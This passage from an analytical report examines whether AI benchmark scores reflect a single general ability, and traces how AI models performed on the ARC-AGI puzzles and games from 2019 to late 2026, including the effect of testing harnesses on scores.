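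That is well above the human figure, but the tests were less varied than they might seem. Nine of the twelve came from MMLU, a single large collection of exam questions, and the three tests of specialised knowledge correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99. None measured spatial ability, and Ilić and Gignac admit that their tests of on-the-spot reasoning were only acceptable. They therefore call the factor "artificial general ability" and avoid the word "intelligence". Gignac had argued in earlier work that language models may show achievement, meaning acquired knowledge and expertise, more than intelligence, which requires coping with novelty. Ilić and Gignac take this possibility seriously in the 2024 paper but leave the question open. Their tests couldn't have settled it, because a model that knew enough might do well on nearly all of them.

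*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) examines how the general factor changed over time. Krakauer gathered scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but more than half of the possible scores were missing. Only 19 models had scores on all five of his core benchmarks, and for these the first component accounted for 90% of the variation. He then divided the models by period, using four of the benchmarks.

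| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

According to Krakauer, the general factor was strongest when every company was building models the same way, by making them larger and training them on more text. It weakened as companies specialised, especially once they released reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

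The 64% is very weak evidence for this because it rests on four models. Krakauer shuffled the scores of the seven models from the previous period to remove any real relationship between the benchmarks. The first component still exceeded 64% in about one shuffle in twenty, and with only four models, chance would produce such a figure more often. The result is therefore consistent with no general factor, and probably with a strong one too. He presents the late split as a description that needs more data.

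The earlier fall, from 92% to 80%, is based on more models. Krakauer argues that general progress over time can't explain it, because the models within each period came out only months apart. But the first period lasted thirteen months and the second six, so models had longer to improve together in the first. Average scores on his core benchmarks also rose from 59% to 80%, which left the later models less room to differ. Correlations tend to shrink when the members of a group are more alike. For example, height predicts weight less well among professional jockeys than in the whole population.

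Krakauer also believes that the general factor hides trade-offs, in which models gain one ability at the expense of another. When he subtracted the first component from the scores on his five core benchmarks, most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, but the subtraction would make correlations negative even without trade-offs. If you subtract a student's average from each of her five marks, the results must add up to zero, so if some are positive, others must be negative. With five equally variable tests, the average correlation must then be −0.25, close to Krakauer's figure.

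In larger samples, a single general factor still explains most of the variation in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explains 75% of the variation across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a leaderboard from July 2026, nearly two years after the first reasoning models. Among the 96 model configurations (models at a given setting, such as how long they reason) with scores on all 12 benchmarks, the first component explained 79% of the variation, and no second component was larger than chance would produce. These results aren't fully independent, since both use data from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis.

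*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a post from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a weaker first component, which explained about half of the variation. This may be because the post used more varied benchmarks, including watching videos and operating a computer. A small second component, of borderline significance, favoured models that were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models with the highest scores on it were all versions of Claude, Anthropic's model.

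Zhu also found signs of more than one dimension when he used some benchmarks to predict others. He hid the scores on each of four benchmarks of economically useful work, then predicted them from the other eleven. A simple average of those eleven explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and a summary with three factors explained 81%. The improvement disappeared with a different family of prediction methods, though these were less accurate overall. One number therefore captures most, but perhaps not quite all, of the differences between models on these tests.

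### How time makes unrelated abilities correlate

Suppose companies release four models a year and test them on translation and chess. Each cell in this made-up table gives a model's translation score, followed by its chess score.

| Year | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 30, 30 | 30, 50 | 50, 30 | 50, 50 |
| 2025 | 50, 50 | 50, 70 | 70, 50 | 70, 70 |
| 2026 | 70, 70 | 70, 90 | 90, 70 | 90, 90 |

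Within any one year, the two abilities are unrelated. In 2024, for instance, the models that scored 50 in translation were no better at chess than those that scored 30. But across all twelve models the correlation is 0.73, only because both scores go up by 20 points a year.

Epoch AI happens to report the same figure, 0.73, as the median correlation between real benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Epoch AI warns that comparing models from a wide range of dates inflates these correlations, since a model from 2019 will do worse than one from 2025 on almost any benchmark.

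Researchers can adjust for this by predicting each model's score from its release date and keeping only the difference between the actual and predicted scores. They can do the same for size, measured by number of parameters.

| Study | Adjusted for | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer, five benchmarks | Release date | First component's share of all variation | 90% | 77% |
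| Krakauer, four benchmarks | Release date | First component's share of all variation | 93% | 81% |
| Zhu | Release date | Main factor's share of the variation that tests have in common | 74.5% | 59.6% |

Kearns (2026) made the adjustment for size in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a study of 19 sets of reasoning and language questions. The adjustment lowered the average correlation between the sets from 0.64 to 0.48.

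Much of the relationship remains in each case, so neither time nor size alone explains it. But Zhu's figures are very uncertain, with a range for the drop that runs from a fall of 33 percentage points to a rise of 5. These adjustments can also remove too much. If a single general ability improved every year, subtracting the yearly trend would remove most of that improvement.

The number of factors also depends on statistical choices. Kearns first found one dominant factor. When he allowed for scores leveling off near the top and bottom of a test, it split into two of similar size. He credits this result partly to separating a model's size from its abilities, but the split was just as clear when he changed only the scale of the scores. A similar change had the opposite effect on Zhu's data, raising the main factor's share from 74.5% to about 92%.

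Even among models of the same age and size, abilities may rise together from causes that have little to do with general reasoning. Companies train their models on much of the same text, which covers history, medicine and programming at once. They also know which benchmarks customers and journalists watch, and can work to raise scores on all of them. A company with more money can afford better data and more training for each subject. Similarly, rich countries tend to win Olympic medals in both rowing and cycling because they can pay for coaches in both, rather than because their rowers are good at cycling.

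### A cause or only a summary

Epoch AI describes two worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers improve them all because customers want them all. Epoch AI takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic worked hard on coding and computer tasks, and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result.

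Psychologists disagree in much the same way about whether the human general factor causes test scores to rise together or only summarises them. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, illustrate the two sides with thermometers and economic indexes. If several thermometers rise and fall together, the factor behind their readings is temperature, which causes the readings to change. An economic index also summarises numbers that move together, but it doesn't cause any company to succeed.

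Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that the general factor is only a summary. According to his sampling theory, each test draws on a sample of many small mental processes, and tests correlate because their samples overlap. For example, three tests that each depend equally on two of three unrelated skills would correlate, because any two of the tests share at least one skill.

| Test | Reading | Arithmetic | Factual knowledge |
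|---|---|---|---|
| Solve a sum written as a story | Yes | Yes | |
| Explain a passage about the French Revolution | Yes | | Yes |
| Estimate a country's wheat harvest | | Yes | Yes |

Any two of these tests share one of their two skills, so if the skills vary equally, each pair correlates at 0.5. The formula then gives the first component a share of (1 + 2 × 0.5)/3, or 67%. Ilić and Gignac found about the same share in language models, but in this example there is no general ability, and no skill that all three tests require.

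Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021) point out in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* that Thomson never said what the small processes in his theory were, and that the theory doesn't explain why human tests cluster into broad groups such as verbal and spatial. They prefer a newer version in which many tests draw on an overlapping set of processes for controlling attention, and fewer tests share the more specialised ones. But they accept that both Spearman's theory and Thomson's can reproduce the correlations.

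The abilities could also help one another grow. A child with a larger vocabulary can follow more complicated arguments, and following them teaches her more words. Van der Maas and colleagues describe a mathematical model of this kind in which each ability has its own independent limit, so there is no common cause, but the scores still correlate. In the simplest version, the correlations are exactly the same as if one general factor had caused them, so correlation data alone can't show which explanation is right. Something similar could happen in AI, since a model that reads better can learn more mathematics from textbooks.

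Developers could test whether abilities rise together by training one copy of a model intensively on a single subject, such as chemistry, and checking whether it then does better at law and programming than a copy without that training. Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and seeing whether scores on it follow the general dimension. This wouldn't require any training, but outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual.

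Researchers can measure breadth without settling the cause. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, define generality as a model's expected performance over a range of tasks, without assuming anything about an underlying intelligence. They also observe that models' scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles followed a different pattern from their rankings on LMArena, where users vote for the answer they prefer. A high score on one well-known test therefore needn't mean a high score on another, though this doesn't refute a general ability, because users may reward a pleasant style.

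### Why a strong factor doesn't reveal a threshold

Even if Spearman was right about a single general ability, it would still be unclear whether that ability has a threshold. Suppose three tests measure only general reasoning, and five successive models score 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 on each. The tests correlate perfectly, and the first component accounts for 100% of the variation. If the models instead score 10, 12, 14, 80 and 82 on each test, both results are the same, despite the jump from 14 to 80. The analysis therefore can't distinguish steady progress from a sudden jump. Van der Maas and colleagues make the related point that, in people, the same network of abilities can develop smoothly or in jumps, depending on its characteristics.

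A more basic problem is that a general factor describes differences between test-takers. On the all-or-nothing view, every healthy adult is a general reasoner, yet adults' scores still produce a general factor. An ability they all have equally can't explain why some score higher than others. Similarly, AI models' scores could produce a strong general factor whether all of the models reasoned generally or none did. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* compares intelligence to physical fitness. Scores on athletic tests would also produce a general factor, even though fitness would not help in some environments, such as on Venus.

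AI abilities are so uneven that a general factor found among models may not apply to people. Most adults would have beaten the language models of 2024 at simple visual puzzles and lost to them on graduate-level chemistry, so no single scale can rank adults and models correctly on both.

The correlations are more useful for planning, because they strengthen the case for retesting a model for every danger whenever it crosses one threshold. Epoch AI publishes an index that combines 41 benchmarks into one score, which could help to decide when to retest. But when Zhu used a simple average to predict results on a hidden benchmark, it was still off by about half of the typical spread between models. His benchmarks also cover areas such as academic knowledge, coding and office work, but not pathogen design.

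Abilities may rise together only because developers work on all of them. In that case, a criminal group could train a mediocre model heavily on breaking into computers, and the model's general score might hardly change.

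## How AI learned to solve unfamiliar puzzles, 2019 to 2026

A record of how AI did on unfamiliar problems over several years might show whether general reasoning arrived suddenly, which correlations between test scores can't. The longest such record comes from ARC-AGI, a series of tests that François Chollet began in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, now runs the tests and an annual competition. AI models did very badly at first on each of the three tests so far, but the best now score above 95% on all of them.

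### Puzzles with coloured grids

Each puzzle in the first test, ARC-AGI-1, contains a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. For example, the first grid might contain several blue shapes, and the second the same shapes with the largest turned red. The solver would have to notice that the rule depends on size rather than position, then turn the largest shape in the new grid red. An answer counts only if every cell is right, and the score is the share of puzzles solved.

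Memorising solutions doesn't help, because every puzzle has a different rule. ARC-AGI-2, the 2025 sequel, usually combines two or more rules in one puzzle, according to Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from the first test and 300 seconds for one from the second. The 100% human score often shown on charts means only that someone solved each puzzle. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) puts the average person's accuracy at 76% on the first test and 60% on the second.

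| Date | System | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | ARC-AGI-1 | 0% |
| 2020 | Winner of the first competition | ARC-AGI-1 | About 20% |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | ARC-AGI-1 | 5% |
| December 2024 | o3, preview version | ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% |
| May 2025 | o3, released version | ARC-AGI-2 | 3% |
| November 2025 | Competition winner | ARC-AGI-2 | 24.03% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | ARC-AGI-2 | 92.5% |
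| December 2026 | Competition winner | ARC-AGI-2 | 91.25% |

The 2020 winner used search instead of insight, trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations, and it did better than GPT-4o did four years later. The foundation credits the first reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, with the first real progress by language models on the puzzles. It says that in March 2026 even the newest language models did poorly if they didn't reason at length first.

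However, OpenAI had trained o3 on the test's public practice puzzles, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. Using 172 times as much computing power raised its score by only about twelve points, to 87.5%. OpenAI later released a different version, which at its medium setting scored 53% on the first ARC-AGI test and 3% on the second, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). Most of the apparent breakthrough in handling new problems therefore didn't carry over to harder puzzles in the same format.

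Scores on the second test then rose quickly, but practice may explain part of the rise. A company can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful ones, repeating this millions of times. The foundation believes that leading models have had this kind of preparation, by accident or on purpose. Its evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3, which received the puzzles as grids of numbers. In its reasoning, the model used the correct colour for each number, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor the colours.

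*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* objects instead that the puzzles have a very specific structure. Each has a single correct answer, which follows from the simplest rule that fits the examples, and the solver never has to explore. The third test removed at least this last limit.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, consists of 135 small games, 110 of them private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can use some combination of five keys, an undo button and a pointer. Nobody explains what the controls do or how to win. In the game tu93, for example, the player has to get through a maze-like space, discover how combat with the guards works, and predict where patrols will go. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

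The foundation also tried to make the games different from one another. It checked whether a single program that solved two games could be less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. If so, it considered the games too similar.

The score depends on how many actions the AI needs in a game it has never seen. For each level, the foundation divides a human baseline, roughly the median number of actions among people who finished the level, by the AI's number and squares the result. If people need 10 actions and an AI needs 20, the AI gets (10/20)², or 25%. If it needs 50, it gets 4%. Only actions in the game count, so thinking longer doesn't lower the score.

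Later levels get more weight. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. An AI that matched people on the first three levels and then got stuck would score (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. One that finished all five but took twice as many actions on each would score only 25%, so the percentage isn't the share of games an AI can win. A score of 100% is well above what most people get. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

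At launch, the best model the foundation tested, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

### What the harness remembers

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026. This surprised OpenAI, because the same model had already finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest part.

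OpenAI ran the model again with two changes. It kept the model's private reasoning from one action to the next, and it summarised older material instead of deleting it, a method called compaction. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model generated a sixth as much text.

Chollet accepted part of the criticism. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses made specially for the test but thought it fair to use general settings available to any customer, provided that testers reported them. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize therefore tested it in two ways. The Standard harness keeps only the notes a model writes for itself, while the Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction.

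| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did better at its lowest effort setting with the memory adapter than at its highest without it. The best run with the adapter also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 without it. That is still around $340 a game, whereas human testers received about $13 per attempt and $5 for each game they finished.

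The widely repeated rise from 7.8% to 99.9% compares one model in the Standard harness with another in the adapter, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. When both models are run in the Standard harness, the improvement is still large, from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months. With reasoning retained, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 38.3% on the easier public games, and Astra reached 99.9% on private ones.

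Which score is the better measure depends on the question. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to rely on its own notes, and the Standard harness is the same for every company's model. But a person who forgot her thoughts after each move would also do badly at these games, and that wouldn't show she couldn't reason. The higher score is more relevant for a warning threshold, because an attacker would use whichever harness worked best.

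*NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes a custom harness with which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1% on the public games, well before Astra's release. Scores like this are hard to interpret, because people who have studied the public games can build their own insights into the harness. Results can also be uneven across games, as the foundation found when it tested a harness that researchers had developed using three games. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one other game, but on another the model scored 0% with or without it.

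### The results by December

Other companies soon caught up with Astra. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100% for GPT-6.2 in November. Scores still differed between harnesses. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored its 100% with the adapter but 70.3% in the Standard harness, where Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%.

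The annual competition is a different test, because entries have to run offline on limited hardware. They can use at most $50 of computing for 120 puzzles, according to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the 2025 winner spent about $0.20 per puzzle. On 4 December 2026 the foundation announced that Yi-Chia Chen had won the ARC-AGI-2 track with 91.25%. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%, which is higher than Astra's score in the Standard harness, though the two were tested on different sets of private games.

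Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes one of the leading entries, which used an open-source language model compressed to fit the hardware. For the grid puzzles, several copies of the model wrote and tested programs that carried out possible rules, and another step revised their answers. For the games, the model tried a few actions at a time to test a guess about the rules, then saved what it had confirmed and ruled out in files it could reread. On the public leaderboards, the entry scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3, the latter in nine hours on a single graphics chip. Frieder attributes these results to many complementary choices.

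People designed these entries for the tests, so their scores are weaker evidence of general reasoning than Astra's. But the scores show that good performance on unfamiliar games doesn't require the largest models. Even methods without neural networks can make some progress on the grids. Case and Danger's program, which searches for the shortest rule that fits the examples, solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each.

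### Whether the jump marks a threshold

On ARC-AGI-3, the best score rose from 0.5% to 99.9% in under six months. A steadily improving ability could have produced this jump, although ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change", which sounds like what one would expect if general reasoning were all-or-nothing.

Suppose a game takes 20 steps and a single mistake loses it. If an AI gets each step right 90% of the time, it wins 0.9²⁰, or 12%, of its games.

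| Reliability per step | Games won |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

Going from 90% to 99% means making a tenth as many mistakes, which is a big improvement but not obviously a new kind of reasoning. Mistakes matter less in the real games, since players can often undo a move or restart a level. However, the scoring formula has a similar effect, because most of the gain in score comes as an AI approaches the number of actions people need. An AI that needs five times as many actions as people scores 4%, one that needs twice as many scores 25%, and one that needs the same number scores 100%.

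Researchers had much the same dispute in 2022 and 2023, when larger language models seemed to suddenly acquire abilities such as multi-digit arithmetic. Critics argued that the tests gave no credit for nearly correct answers, and that many of the jumps disappeared when testers gave partial credit.

The ARC record gives another reason for doubt, because scores have jumped three times, once on each test. ARC Prize described o3 in December 2024 as a "step-function increase" too. A series of AI models can go from lacking general reasoning to having it only once. Someone who thinks Astra made that change has to explain why the earlier jumps were different, perhaps because practice on similar puzzles inflated the scores. ARC Prize also designs each new test around things that current AI can't do, so scores always start low and any rapid improvement looks like the arrival of general reasoning.

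Some evidence fits the all-or-nothing view better. Before launch, the foundation expected AI to need more actions than people even when it won. But Astra, with the adapter and at maximum effort, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize reports a "more binary-like pattern", in which the best models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works. A model may therefore come to understand a particular game all at once, though the number of games it understands could still grow gradually.

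The November list also has few models with middling scores. Of the 19 entries with an ARC-AGI-3 score, ten are at about 10% or below, six are above 96%, and only three are in between, at 30%, 35% and 72%. The list doesn't label the harness, which may exaggerate the gap. The 20-step model would produce the same pattern, because in it an AI wins between 20% and 80% of its games only if its reliability per step is between about 92% and 99%. A steadily improving series of AIs would pass through that range quickly.

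Recordings of the games would be more informative than the final scores, because they could show whether mistakes per step fell steadily from one model to the next or dropped suddenly in every kind of game.

### Astra on other tests

Astra's scores elsewhere, which OpenAI reported and the AGI Society collected, are much more uneven.

| Test | What it covers | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very difficult mathematics | 97.6% |
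| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Work by AI agents | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks on a command line | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert academic questions | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | Automated work | 41.4% |

Percentages on different tests aren't comparable, so Astra's scores don't show that it is more than twice as good at mathematics as at automated work. A pupil might get 95% on one mathematics paper and 40% on another only because the second had harder questions. Tests also differ in how they give partial credit, and some contain faulty questions that make a score of 100% impossible. The harness can also change scores a lot, as it did on ARC-AGI-3. Comparing Astra with people, or with an earlier model, on the same test under the same conditions would be more informative.

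The low scores still matter because a system that learns new games more efficiently than most people, yet fails more than half of a test of automated work, either hasn't fully generalised or lacks something else that the work requires. Unlike the games, which have fixed rules and definite goals, office work involves colleagues who change their minds.

ARC Prize draws a similar distinction. It said at launch that a near-perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and repeated this when Astra got one. It considers the result meaningful progress towards generalisation, but says the games aren't as complex or open-ended as the real world. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

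The AGI Society compared Astra's results with many other proposed tests of general intelligence. These included Turing's decades-old imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, and tests that require a robot to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen or a machine to do paid human jobs. Nobody had run many of these tests on Astra, and for the imitation game the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. The society also warned against crediting Astra with other systems' work. For example, a more capable internal model produced OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it.

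When Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived, Gary Marcus responded by pointing to ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage had proposed. The tasks are far more varied than the ARC games. They include following a new film, understanding a novel, writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, writing accurate biographies and legal briefs, producing 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and making a Nobel-calibre discovery. The other two, learning a new video game within hours and translating mathematicians' proofs into a form that a computer can check, are close to things AI can now do. Judges would probably find it much harder to agree on the screenplay, so even with a list this concrete, people could still argue about whether an AI had managed eight of the ten.
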